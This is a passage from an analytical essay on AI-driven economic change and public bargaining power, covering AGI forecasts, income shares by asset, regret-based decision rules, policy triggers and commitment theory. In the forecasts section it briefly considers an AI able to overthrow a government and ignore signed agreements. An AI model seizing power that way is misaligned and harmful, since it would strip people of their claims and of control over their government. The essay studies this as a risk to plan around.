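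Political power over permits and laws is even harder to measure. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay in the newsletter Free Systems, cites a spring 2026 Fox News poll of Americans in which at most 1% of respondents named AI as the most important issue facing the country. The essay also draws on a collection of three years of AI bills in state legislatures. The bills about work were modest, and most limited how employers use AI to monitor, hire or fire people.

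By November voters seemed to care more. Reuters wrote that the midterm elections "swung partly on a backlash to the rapid AI buildout", while Barr said that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers. One clause in a news report is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how much of the backlash came from fear for jobs and how much from dislike of having a data centre nearby. The difference may not matter much to someone negotiating over permits.

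### Whether leverage rises before it falls

The New York legislator Alex Bores argues in *AI Is Moving Fast* that time is already running out, because it is far harder to demand stakes in companies after they have captured the value than to design a scheme while the technology is still taking shape. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning add that governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes. If AI produces most of the wealth, governments will hand out money to citizens instead of collecting it from them, and can more easily ignore them. People may therefore lose the power to get large-scale redistribution before they see that they need it.

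*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* places the peak of the public's power in the future. It predicts serious backlash, with concrete demands for punitive policies, only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. By recent estimates, the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so two points would have been enough to change the result in 2024. The essay calls the threshold a guess. The vote estimates come from ordinary downturns, in which the economy shrinks as people lose their jobs, and an AI boom could be very different.

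If that is right, relying on what AI companies offer now is a mistake. The essay describes their proposals as a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun. The companies chose the terms, so the public may not accept them as legitimate, and no organised group can hold the companies to them. When people organise, they will probably ask for much more, such as a ban on AI in certain industries or a veto for workers over automation. The essay notes that the New Deal came out of strikes and the threat of something more radical. It recommends that the companies publish data on how AI affects jobs and leave the contract to the people affected.

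The November elections count against the claim that backlash has to wait for unemployment, but the essay's own evidence is a more serious problem for it. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050 under rapid AI progress, which is a two-point rise only if unemployment starts at 4% or less. They expected a larger fall in the share of adults who work or look for work, and people who have given up looking don't count as unemployed. A great deal of work could therefore disappear without unemployment rising by two points.

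Bores, Huang and Manning worry about the public's ability to impose terms, while the essay is about its willingness to try. Job losses could make people more willing to bargain but less able to impose terms. The leverage people use would then rise before falling, and the best moment to bargain would come when many people were angry but employers still needed most of them. Nobody can say whether that moment would last five years or five months. A negotiator who waits for it needs a draft ready, and the essay warns that there may be only a couple of years to prepare one.

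There is also an economic reason to expect leverage to rise. Growiec and colleagues predict higher wages for people whose tasks are essential and hard to automate, because all other work has to wait for theirs. A union of such workers could get more in 2030 than it could today. Most people would not belong to it, so the general public would gain leverage only if those workers bargained on the public's behalf.

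Leverage may matter less than all of them assume. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour employers don't value much, especially the elderly. Such transfers need not stop. But elderly people vote in a society where most voters work, expect to grow old and have ageing parents. If nobody's labour were worth much, the taxpayers would be the owners of machines, who wouldn't expect to need the transfers themselves. Trammell and Ho accept that people might want a stronger guarantee. Their example is good evidence that leverage can last for a time after people stop working, but weaker evidence that it would last permanently.

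### Which assets will earn the income

People who design an entitlement need to know how much work an AI-run economy will leave for people, whether AI companies will keep their profits or compete them away, whether the country will be able to tax the owners, and above all which assets will earn the income. Barr said that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with widely shared gains, or could enrich the owners of a few winning companies, and that no one knows how widely the benefits will spread.

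Growiec and colleagues have a more definite answer for the long run. They describe production as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Here *Y* is output and *K* is physical capital, which includes computers and robots as well as buildings and ordinary machines. The thinking that directs this capital comes from people (*H*) or from AI software (*AI*), and *G* combines the two. Capital and thinking are complements, so adding much more of one helps little without more of the other.

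A simple version of the formula is *Y* = 2*KS*/(*K* + *S*), where *S* = *H* + *AI*, so software can replace people in every task. If *K* and *H* are both 1, and owners and workers are paid according to what a little more of their input would add to output, income splits as follows as software improves.

| AI software compared with human work | Income to physical capital | Income to AI software | Income to workers | Output lost if everyone stops working |
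|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Equal | 67% | 17% | 17% | 25% |
| 4 times | 83% | 13% | 3% | 4% |
| 9 times | 91% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 99 times | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Software's share rises at first and then dwindles, because software becomes abundant while computers and robots stay scarce. In practice companies would build more machines, which would slow the shift. Growiec and colleagues expect the same pattern if AI can do every essential task, with physical capital eventually earning nearly everything, though AI software's share may rise sharply first. Labour's share is an unreliable warning of lost leverage, as the last column shows. When software first matches human work, workers still get a third of their former share of income, but a general strike cuts output by only a quarter instead of stopping it entirely.

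The long run is quite different if even a few essential tasks still need people. Software's share again falls towards zero, but workers keep a substantial part of income because the work only they can do is scarce. A general strike would still stop production. People's leverage might therefore dip during the transition and then recover, which would make waiting much safer than it looks.

Growiec and colleagues use this framework to survey proposed policies, and a policy's lasting effect depends mostly on which asset it touches:

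- *Taxes on AI software.* These reduce inequality at first, perhaps more than a tax on capital would, because so few people own the software. The effect fades along with software's share of income. Bores would fund his scheme partly with a token tax, which charges companies for each unit of AI use, so that part of it has this weakness.
- *Taxes on computers, robots and other capital.* These keep working after full automation if the government pays out the proceeds equally and the payments grow with capital income. Owners may move capital abroad or lobby for smaller payments.
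- *Permits to build computers and robots.* Selling these has a similar effect to taxing the machines, but companies would find it harder to evade, since they pay before they build.
- *Taxes on land and energy.* Land can't move abroad and electricity is easy to meter, but natural resources earn less than 5% of income today.
- *Taxes on consumption.* These help during the transition, but could miss much of the economy if AI systems use output for purposes other than human consumption.
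- *Capital for everyone.* Giving each person a stake that they can't sell is the only option here that changes who owns things. The payments rise automatically as capital grows.

The survey makes physical capital the best single guess for the long run, but it deliberately leaves out how much market power companies have. If one company had the best software and nobody could copy it, that company might keep income that the model assigns to the owners of computers. A claim on a company that runs its own data centres covers both software and hardware, and Sanders's bill would reach makers of AI hardware and robots as well as AI developers. A stake in a single developer that rents its computers would cover much less.

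Foreign ownership is a separate problem. In the framework, income that goes to foreigners is equivalent, for a country's residents, to income that autonomous AI systems keep, because residents receive neither. A country without AI companies therefore has to ask which assets it can reach, as well as which will produce income.

### Which answers could arrive in time

Effects on employment show up fastest. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say a public dashboard will update their main results every month. If the gap spreads from 25-year-olds to 45-year-olds, people will know within a few months. People would also learn from trials how households treat a stake they can't sell, if somebody starts the trials soon.

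Evidence on profits will also arrive early, but it could be misleading. Growiec and colleagues think that AI companies are currently keeping prices low to grow quickly. Someone who looked only at today's low profits might decide that AI is becoming a commodity and that the companies' stock isn't worth having. A few years later, software's share of income might be rising fast, and the same person would want only that stock. If the model is right, both conclusions would be wrong for the long run. People who take early data at face value could do worse than if they chose at random, and waiting longer would help only if they waited until after software's share peaks. It would be better to watch whether the income is going to software or to the machines it runs on, and whether a shortage of machines is limiting output.

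People may not find out in time whether they will remain essential. The only conclusive proof that AI can do every essential task is for it to do them all, and by then workers will have nothing left to withhold. Anyone who waits for this proof before bargaining will therefore bargain without labour's leverage. Partial evidence, such as robots working on building sites, will come earlier, and people will have to act on that.

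### Turning forecasts into a value for *q*

If a forecaster gives a chance *p* that something happens within *t* years, and the yearly risk is constant, the hazard rate is

λ = −ln(1 − *p*)/*t*

Most forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). That left about 13 months, or 1.08 years, so the hazard rate is 1.05/1.08, or about 0.97 a year. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, about 13.1 years away, so the rate is 0.693/13.1, or about 0.05 a year. If people wait five years and lose their leverage as soon as the event happens, *q* is about 99% on Legg's forecast and 23% on Erdil's.

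The arrival of AGI is only a rough proxy for the loss of human leverage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). An election two months later turned partly on AI, which suggests that people still had some leverage even if Huang and Brockman were right.

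Other forecasts describe events that seem closer to a loss of leverage. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development down, as Patel reports in *Paul Christiano* (2026). In the debate with Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion (rapid progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert) before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at around 20%.

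Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, falls between those extremes. He expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He gave no probability, so the table uses an even chance within two and a half years. It also shows what happens if people keep their leverage for some years after the event. With a delay of *L* years, only an event in the first 5 − *L* years can end leverage during the wait, so *q* = 1 − e^(−λ(5 − *L*)).

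| Forecast | Hazard rate a year | *q* with no delay | *q* with a 2-year delay | *q* with a 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: minimal AGI | 0.97 | 99% | 95% | 62% |
| Christiano: AI able to overthrow the government | 0.41 | 87% | 70% | 33% |
| Kokotajlo: AI better than any expert | at least 0.33 | at least 81% | at least 63% | at least 28% |
| Hassabis: AGI | 0.28 | 75% | 56% | 24% |
| Erdil: AI better than any expert | 0.11 | 41% | 27% | 10% |
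| Erdil: full automation | 0.05 | 23% | 15% | 5% |

In the running example, waiting breaks even when *q* is about 44%. Only Erdil's forecasts favour waiting if there is no delay, but a four-year delay leaves only Legg's in favour of acting now. Few people try to forecast the length of the delay, but it matters about as much as the widely debated date of AGI. The choice of event also matters, because Erdil's *q* is 41% or 23% depending on which of his two answers a negotiator uses.

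Christiano's forecast is a better estimate of when people lose power than of how much they gain by signing early. An AI that could overthrow the government could also ignore any agreement the government had signed, and Growiec and colleagues say that their policies would be irrelevant after an AI takeover. The risk of a takeover is no reason to sign sooner, because a takeover would destroy people's claims whether or not they had secured them.

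### How far to trust the forecasts

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored the previous 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. It seems to have done so in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

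A scorecard compiled in October is likely to find forecasts that were too slow, because events can show that a year-end forecast was too slow before the year is over, but nobody can be sure that one was too fast until the year ends. That can't explain a gap between 32% and 94%, but it is a reason not to read too much into the smaller misses.

Forecasts about the economy have done better. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks the loudest predictions about AI. Only one of the five it has settled came true, and it was about a mathematics competition. Three of the four that failed were about work: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, or join the workforce as agents by a certain date. Five predictions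 chosen for their loudness prove very little, but they fit the pattern in Todd's larger set.

Leverage depends more on the economy than on test scores. A negotiator should therefore expect AI capabilities to arrive sooner than most experts say, but allow for a longer delay before those capabilities change who depends on whom. These corrections move *q* in opposite directions.

Todd found that what company leaders predicted for six months' time tended to take six to 18 months, so their forecasts need a separate correction. At the top of that range, Legg's 13 months would become 39, the hazard rate would fall to 0.32, and *q* over five years, with no delay, would fall to about 80%. Hassabis's two and a half years would become seven and a half, and his *q* would fall from 75% to 37%, which is enough to change the decision. Experts tend to make the opposite error and expect progress to take longer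 than it does. If full automation took half as long as Erdil thinks, his *q* would rise from 23% to 41%. Both adjustments apply a record of short-term forecasts to much longer periods, so they show how sensitive *q* is and shouldn't replace the original numbers.

The calculations also use a five-year wait under every forecast, which is probably their weakest assumption, because slow AI progress delays the evidence as well as the loss of leverage. If only full automation will show which assets earn the income, Erdil's forecast gives people an even chance of waiting more than 13 years to find out. If full automation also ended their leverage without delay, they would lose it on the day they learned the answer. Waiting would then be useless, even though Erdil's forecast seems to be the best argument for it.

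People need to estimate whether good evidence about the right claim will arrive before employers, governments and AI companies stop needing them. Payroll data and company accounts come out on a fixed schedule, so slower AI development would give people more of this evidence while they could still bargain. It wouldn't help with evidence that comes only from more capable AI, because it would delay that evidence along with the loss of leverage.

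## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

Forecasts of AI progress imply values of *q* anywhere from 5% to 99%, so a negotiator can cite an expert in support of either waiting or signing at once. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the probabilities are not known, and three of them give different answers in the running example.

### Three rules for the same choice

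The most familiar rule is to compare expected values over a range of estimates. Fixing a claim now is worth 60 whatever *q* is, waiting is worth 100 − 90*q*, and the partial agreement is worth 90 − 50*q*. Waiting is best if *q* is below 25%, the partial agreement if *q* is between 25% and 60%, and fixing a claim now if *q* is above 60%. People whose estimates run from 30% to 55% can all support the partial agreement without settling on a number. If estimates run from 5% to 99%, any of the three options could be best.

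They could average the estimates instead. All three values change in a straight line as *q* changes, so only the average matters, and someone who thinks 10% and 90% equally likely should make the same choice as someone certain of 50%. But averaging requires weights, and if nobody knows how far to trust each forecaster, the weights are guesses too.

The other two rules need no probabilities. Under *maxmin*, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, people choose the option whose worst possible result is best. Under *minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what they get and the most they could have got in the same circumstances.

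| Choice today | Leverage lasts | Leverage is lost | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a claim now | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Wait | 100 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Sign a partial agreement | 90 | 40 | 40 | 20 |

Someone who fixes a claim and then keeps their leverage gets 60 instead of the 100 they would have got by waiting, a regret of 40. Someone who waits and loses their leverage gets 10 instead of 60, a regret of 50. The partial agreement is never the best choice in hindsight, but it is at most 20 short of the best. People who want to minimise their maximum regret therefore sign the partial agreement, while people who follow maxmin fix a claim now.

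TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends the regret rule for elected decision-makers who may have to justify their choices afterwards. The same slides describe a compromise by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who averaged each option's best and worst results, weighted by a "coefficient of optimism". In this table, a coefficient of 75% gives every option the same score as a *q* of 25%, so choosing the coefficient is no easier than choosing *q*.

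### When nobody knows which claim is right

The figure of 60 for fixing a claim assumes that the two worlds are equally likely. If people don't trust those odds either, they have to consider four possible states.

| Choice today | Stock is right, leverage lasts | Stock is right, leverage is lost | Land is right, leverage lasts | Land is right, leverage is lost | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
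| Fix a claim on stock | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Fix a claim on land and energy | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Wait | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Sign a partial agreement | 90 | 40 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

Fixing a claim no longer looks safe, because its worst case is now 20. Both rules favour the partial agreement, because it has the highest worst case and the smallest maximum regret.

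This result depends on which options are in the table. Suppose people could fix half a claim on stock and half a claim on land. If each half pays half as much as the full claim, they get 50 + 10 = 60 in every state. The worst case is 60 and the largest regret is 40, both better than under the partial agreement. Someone who can't tell which claim is right should therefore ask about a mixture before accepting anything else. A mixture may be harder to get, though, because people would have to bargain with landowners as well as AI companies.

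But the mixture protects only against worlds somebody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a "residual state" to stand for whatever the decision-maker failed to list. Nobody can say what would happen in it, so they suggest bounding how well or badly each choice could turn out there. Suppose income in an AI-run economy goes to some third asset, and claims on stock and land both pay 20. The mixture then also pays 20, so its worst case falls to 20. Its largest regret rises to 80, because people who had waited and kept their leverage could have asked for the third asset and got 100. If the partial agreement still pays 90 or 40 in that world, both rules favour it again. So the case for leaving the form of a claim open is stronger if people doubt that they have listed the right candidates.

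Dominitz and Manski also propose a way to give far-fetched states less influence than plausible ones. The decision-maker multiplies the regret in each state by a weight between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, the weights don't have to add up to 1, so people can change one without changing the others. In the two-state table, suppose lasting leverage has a weight of 1. Waiting becomes the best choice once the weight on losing leverage drops below 0.2, because waiting's regret of 50 in that state then counts for less than 10, the regret from signing a partial agreement and keeping leverage. The weights are still a matter of judgement, and two negotiators who disagree about *q* will probably disagree about them too.

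### Objections to both rules

Maxmin ignores everything except the worst case. Even if waiting yielded a million when leverage lasted, people in the two-state table would have to fix a claim at 60, because waiting could leave them with 10. Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic", according to lecture slides from cemmap, an econometrics research centre in London. He also complained that no amount of evidence might be enough to change the decision of someone who followed it. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) similarly proves that when data can only partly reveal which policy is better, people who follow maxmin keep the status quo whatever the data show. For entitlements, the status quo is no agreement, which has the lowest worst case of all, so at least here the rule doesn't lead to inaction.

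One reply is to apply maxmin to a range of probabilities. People who are confident that *q* is between 5% and 40% can calculate each option's lowest expected value in that range, which is 60 for fixing a claim, 64 for waiting and 70 for the partial agreement. If new evidence lowers the top of the range to 20%, waiting rises to 82 and the partial agreement to 80, so they should wait. The rule is still cautious, but it now takes evidence into account. A second reply is that extreme caution can be reasonable when the worst case is a household with no income, though it is harder to defend for anything people would receive above a decent minimum.

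Minimising regret has a stranger flaw, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. Adding an option that nobody takes can change which of the others people choose. Suppose the companies offer a fourth deal, which pays 100 if people lose their leverage and nothing if they keep it. Its largest regret is 100, so people who minimise their largest regret turn it down. But it raises the best possible result after a loss of leverage from 60 to 100, so the partial agreement's largest regret rises from 20 to 60, while the largest regret from fixing a claim stays at 40. People who would have signed the partial agreement now fix a claim instead.

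Dominitz and Manski would reply that consistency across hypothetical choices is not valuable in itself, and that a rule should be judged by how well people do when they use it. A legislature that decides once, from one list of options, may never face the problem. But if the companies helped to write the list, they could add offers to steer the result.

Defenders of expected value object to both rules, arguing that people who refuse to name a probability still act as if they had one. Anyone who signs the partial agreement acts like someone who thinks *q* is between 25% and 60%. That is true, but two people can agree that a regret of 20 is tolerable while one thinks *q* is 10% and the other thinks it is 90%. Savage himself later published principles (1954) that imply maximising expected value, measured by how much the decision-maker cares about each result. *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951)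 had already compared the competing rules by the general principles each satisfies, and decades of further work have not produced a rule that everybody accepts.

### How regret changed the timing of climate policy

Climate economists have applied the regret rule on a much larger scale to a decision about timing. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published assumptions about economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming into 100 different models. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each model, then calculated how each path would perform if any other model were right.

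The path that minimizes the largest regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050, nearly 30 years earlier than the path with the highest expected value when all models are weighted equally. The date is earlier because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as great. In the worst cases, warming permanently slows economic growth. The path with the smallest average regret also reaches net zero in 2050, so the result doesn't depend only on extreme cases.

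Minimising regret therefore leads to early action when acting too late could be much worse than acting too soon. In the two-state table the two mistakes are about equally bad, with a regret of 40 for fixing a claim too early and 50 for waiting too long, so the rule leads to a compromise. The rule is likely to favour earlier and firmer commitments for anyone who thinks losing leverage would be a catastrophe rather than just a poor outcome.

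Rennels and colleagues considered only paths that were best in at least one of their models. The same procedure would have excluded the partial agreement, which isn't best in either column of the two-state table. The remaining options would have been to fix a claim or to wait, and the regret rule would have favoured fixing a claim. Analysts who generate options by asking what would be ideal in each possible future can easily overlook a good hedge.

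### Why doubt can hasten or delay a deal

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from *ambiguity*, where they don't. More risk usually makes it worthwhile to keep an option open for longer, but ambiguity can favour either waiting longer or acting sooner. Two pairs of economists explain why. Both assume a decision-maker who considers a range of probabilities and judges each choice by the least favourable one, as in the version of maxmin that responds to evidence.

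Miao and Wang (2004), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, give an example in which ambiguity makes an investor act sooner. The investor can pay 145 for a project that is currently worth 100. The project's value rises or falls by half in each of the next two periods, and the investor values money received one period later at a fifth of its amount. If the value rises to 150, investing at once earns 5, while waiting earns 80 if the value rises again. With a known 50% chance of that second rise, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, so the investor waits. If the chance might be as low as 25%, an investor who judges by the worst case values waiting at only 4 and invests at once.

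Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, reach the opposite conclusion about a firm deciding when to build a factory. Suppose interest is negligible and the factory costs 100. It would earn 35 this year, then 160 next year in a boom or 40 in a slump. A firm that waits a year will build only in a boom. If the chance of a boom is known to be 50%, building now is worth 35 and waiting 30. If the chance could be as low as 30%, building now is worth 11 and waiting 18, so the firm waits.

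Ambiguity makes waiting less valuable in both examples. Miao and Wang's investor receives a settled amount for acting, so doubt about the odds affects only the value of waiting. The firm that builds a factory, by contrast, still doesn't know whether there will be a boom, and has 120 at stake. The firm that waits has only 60 at stake, because it can avoid the slump by not building. Doubt therefore reduces the value of building more than the value of waiting. Miao and Wang derive both results from one general model, in which the effect on timing depends on whether acting or waiting has the more ambiguous payoff.

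The same reversal occurs in the running example if people can only fix a claim or wait. If *q* is known to be 35%, waiting is worth 68.5 and they should wait. If *q* could be anywhere from 20% to 50%, waiting is worth only 55 in the worst case, so they should fix a claim, which is worth 60. If they also doubt the odds of the two worlds, and the chance that stock is the right claim could be as low as 40%, a claim on stock is worth only 52 in the worst case. That is less than the 55 from waiting, so they should wait.

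Doubt about future leverage is therefore a good reason to accept a claim whose value is fairly certain, such as a guaranteed minimum income that rises with the economy. It is a weaker reason to accept shares in AI companies, since people who don't know how long their leverage will last probably don't know what the shares will be worth either. Any claim is also ambiguous if the other side might not honour it.

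Some evidence suggests that people react to ambiguity in this way. Izhakian and Yermack's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options* examined when executives used their options to buy company shares at a fixed price. Executives waited longer when the share price was volatile and acted earlier when the probabilities of its future movements were more ambiguous. That matches Miao and Wang's case, because an executive who uses the option can often sell the shares at once for a known sum. But the executives were deciding about their own money in a liquid market, and nobody has run a comparable study of governments.

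### Planning with signposts

People can choose a plan that changes as events unfold instead of making one final choice. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes a method in which analysts use computers to test a strategy against a very large number of possible futures, without trying to say which are likely. They look for the conditions in which the strategy fails, and then revise it or prepare a response.

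Readers can run a small version of this test by hand on the partial agreement's payoff after people lose their leverage, which is supposed to be 40 but could be wrong. If it were below 20, fixing a claim would have the smaller maximum regret and the higher worst-case payoff in both the two-state and four-state tables. So before people argue about *q*, they should check that the guaranteed part of any partial agreement would still be worth at least 20 to them when they can no longer defend it.

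In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a related method, *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, for long-term water planning. Planners map several sequences of actions and work out when each action would stop being good enough. They then choose *signposts*, which are measurements to watch, and *triggers*, which are the values at which they will switch to another action. For example, a city might raise its sea walls now and start work on a storm barrier once the sea has risen by a certain amount.

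Some AI policy proposals already look like this. Anthropic (2026), an AI company, sorts its recommendations for the US economy into three tiers, using the unemployment rate as the main trigger. The first tier, at around 5% unemployment, includes wage insurance and training grants. The second, at around 10%, includes longer unemployment benefits. The third applies when unemployment exceeds its historical peaks. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* likewise includes cash and training that expand automatically once disruption passes set thresholds. Most rules for AI itself are vaguer. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), prominent frameworks allow for later changes but don't specify what information should trigger them.

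Unemployment may be the wrong signpost. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a scenario for 2030 in which people work fewer hours on less secure contracts, but the headline unemployment rate barely moves, so governments do nothing. The economists who expected unemployment of only 6% even under rapid AI progress would presumably not expect Anthropic's second tier to begin. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, labour's share of income and the number of people looking for work, but gives no trigger values for them.

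A late trigger does less harm to relief programmes than to entitlements. Anthropic notes that a US scheme from 1970 for extending unemployment benefits often starts late, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Those extensions still helped people, because Congress could pay them whenever it chose. People must obtain a claim on AI companies, by contrast, while the companies still need something from them. Anthropic places public wealth funds and shares for workers in its third tier, as ideas that need more research. By the time unemployment is higher than it has ever been, few employers will fear a strike. Its proposal for investment accounts for every American avoids this problem, because it belongs to the first tier and "must start before disruption is visible". Anthropic's reason is that investments need time to grow, but the need to secure claims while people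 still have bargaining power supports the same timing.

People can work out how reliable a signpost has to be without knowing *q*. Suppose they plan to wait, but to fix a claim as soon as a signpost shows that they are about to lose their leverage. If the warning comes in time, they get 60 instead of 10. Dominitz and Manski describe the standard way to judge such a plan: average its results over the signals people might see in each state, then compare regrets. If leverage is going to be lost and the chance of a timely warning is *h*, the plan's average regret is 50(1 − *h*), which is less than the partial agreement's 20 only if *h* is above 60%. False alarms also cause regret, because people who fix a claim unnecessarily get 60 when they could have had 100. If leverage would have lasted, the chance of a false alarm has to be below 50% for the plan's average regret to be less than 20.

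A warning is timely only if people can still finish a deal after they see it. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law, a signpost that appears one year before people lose their leverage comes too late. So people should choose signposts by working backwards from the time they need, and prefer early signs to conclusive ones, even though early signs produce more false alarms. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, and that monitoring dwindles to occasional check-ins if nobody pays to maintain the indicators.

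Governments could save time by deciding on the response in advance. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies and government agencies would file plans for responding to certain events, possibly backed by bonds that they forfeit if they don't act. The register is meant for dangerous incidents, but a law could similarly transfer shares to the public automatically when a trigger is reached. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop in Washington where some of the 46 participants proposed automatic triggers for measures such as larger unemployment benefits. Others objected that governments have only ever built such policies after a crisis forced them to. If they are right, people can't rely on a signpost to produce a deal in time and would have to use their current leverage to get the trigger into law.

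## Deciding how much to fix and how much to leave open

A law that transfers shares to the public once unemployment passes some level settles one question today and leaves others for later. Most agreements do the same, so people rarely have to choose between signing everything and signing nothing. Agreements also differ in how hard they are to break. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, measured the strength of a government's commitment by how much the government would lose by going back on it. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, used the chance that a central bank abandons its plan in any given period, with zero chance meaning complete commitment.

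*Discretion* is the freedom of later decision-makers to choose based on what they know at the time. It seems clearly worth preserving when nobody knows what an AI-run economy will look like. But it also means having no guarantee about what those decision-makers will do, as Barro and Gordon (1981) point out in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*.

### How a free hand can defeat itself

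Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always does what is best at the moment can end up worse off than one that follows a rule, even if it is well informed and everyone agrees on its goals. In one of their examples, society would prefer to have no houses on a certain flood plain, but if people build there anyway, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and society ends up with the unwanted houses and the expense of protecting them. A law against building would have prevented both. The problem arises even though the government considers the whole future whenever it decides, because by then the builders have already acted on what they expected it to do.

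An entitlement of unlimited size would have the same weakness. Suppose an AI company can spend 50 on a data centre that will earn 100. Once it is built, the government could take up to 80 of the earnings, and taking all 80 would be best for the public. But a company that expects to keep only 20 won't spend 50, so the public gets nothing. If the government could bind itself to taking only 40, the company would build and the public would get 40, so the public can gain from a limit on its own claim.

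A good reputation can sometimes substitute for a formal rule. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon describe a central bank that benefits from creating more inflation than people expect. People learn to expect it, so the bank ends up with high inflation and no benefit. It would do better to promise zero inflation and keep its promise, and better still to break the promise once people believed it. But if it breaks the promise, people distrust it for one period.

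A central bank that breaks a promise of zero inflation gains exactly as much as it loses in the following period. Since it discounts the later loss, it would break the promise, so nobody believes it. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*) times the rate under full discretion, where *d* is what a gain of 1 next period is worth to it today. If *d* is 0.9, that is about 5% of the discretionary rate, which is nearly as good as a binding rule. If *d* is 0.5, it is a third. AI companies that expect to need the public's cooperation for decades have a *d* close to 1 in their dealings with it, while those that expect to need nothing from the public after next year have a *d* close to zero, so concern for their reputation gives them little reason to keep their promises.

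### What rigid rules get wrong

The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action every time from rules that set out in advance how policymakers must respond to different circumstances. An entitlement that pays 5% of national output is the second kind. The payment rises and falls with output, and nobody has to decide the amount each year.

But people can write responses only to circumstances they have thought of. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, studied a government that can adopt only a simple rule, zero inflation, which stops it from softening shocks to the economy. It will regret the rule when a shock is large. If it keeps its discretion this year, it can still adopt the rule next year, so it holds a real option.

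In their numerical example, a government that had to choose once and for all would always choose the rule. A government that can wait prefers discretion 30% of the time, and about 35% of the time if the variance of the shocks is a tenth larger. Even so, the chance that it goes five years without adopting the rule is only about 0.25%.

This government can afford to wait because its power to commit never shrinks, which people with declining leverage can't assume.

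### A minimum with freedom above it

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos worked out how much freedom to leave a later decision-maker who will have better information but will also be tempted to misuse that freedom. They mainly consider a person saving for retirement, but they also apply the results to governments. The same mathematics works for a public AI fund.

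Suppose the fund holds 100. A later government will spend an amount *c* now and save *k* for the future, and the people who set up the fund can restrict its choices in advance. They want the government to maximise

θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*)

where *U* and *W* measure the benefits of spending and saving, and θ is how urgently people turn out to need money now. The later government will instead maximise

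θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. The lower β is, the more it is tempted to spend. Only the later government will observe θ. If outsiders could verify θ, the designers could write a formula for every case and leave no discretion at all. If β were 1, they could leave complete freedom.

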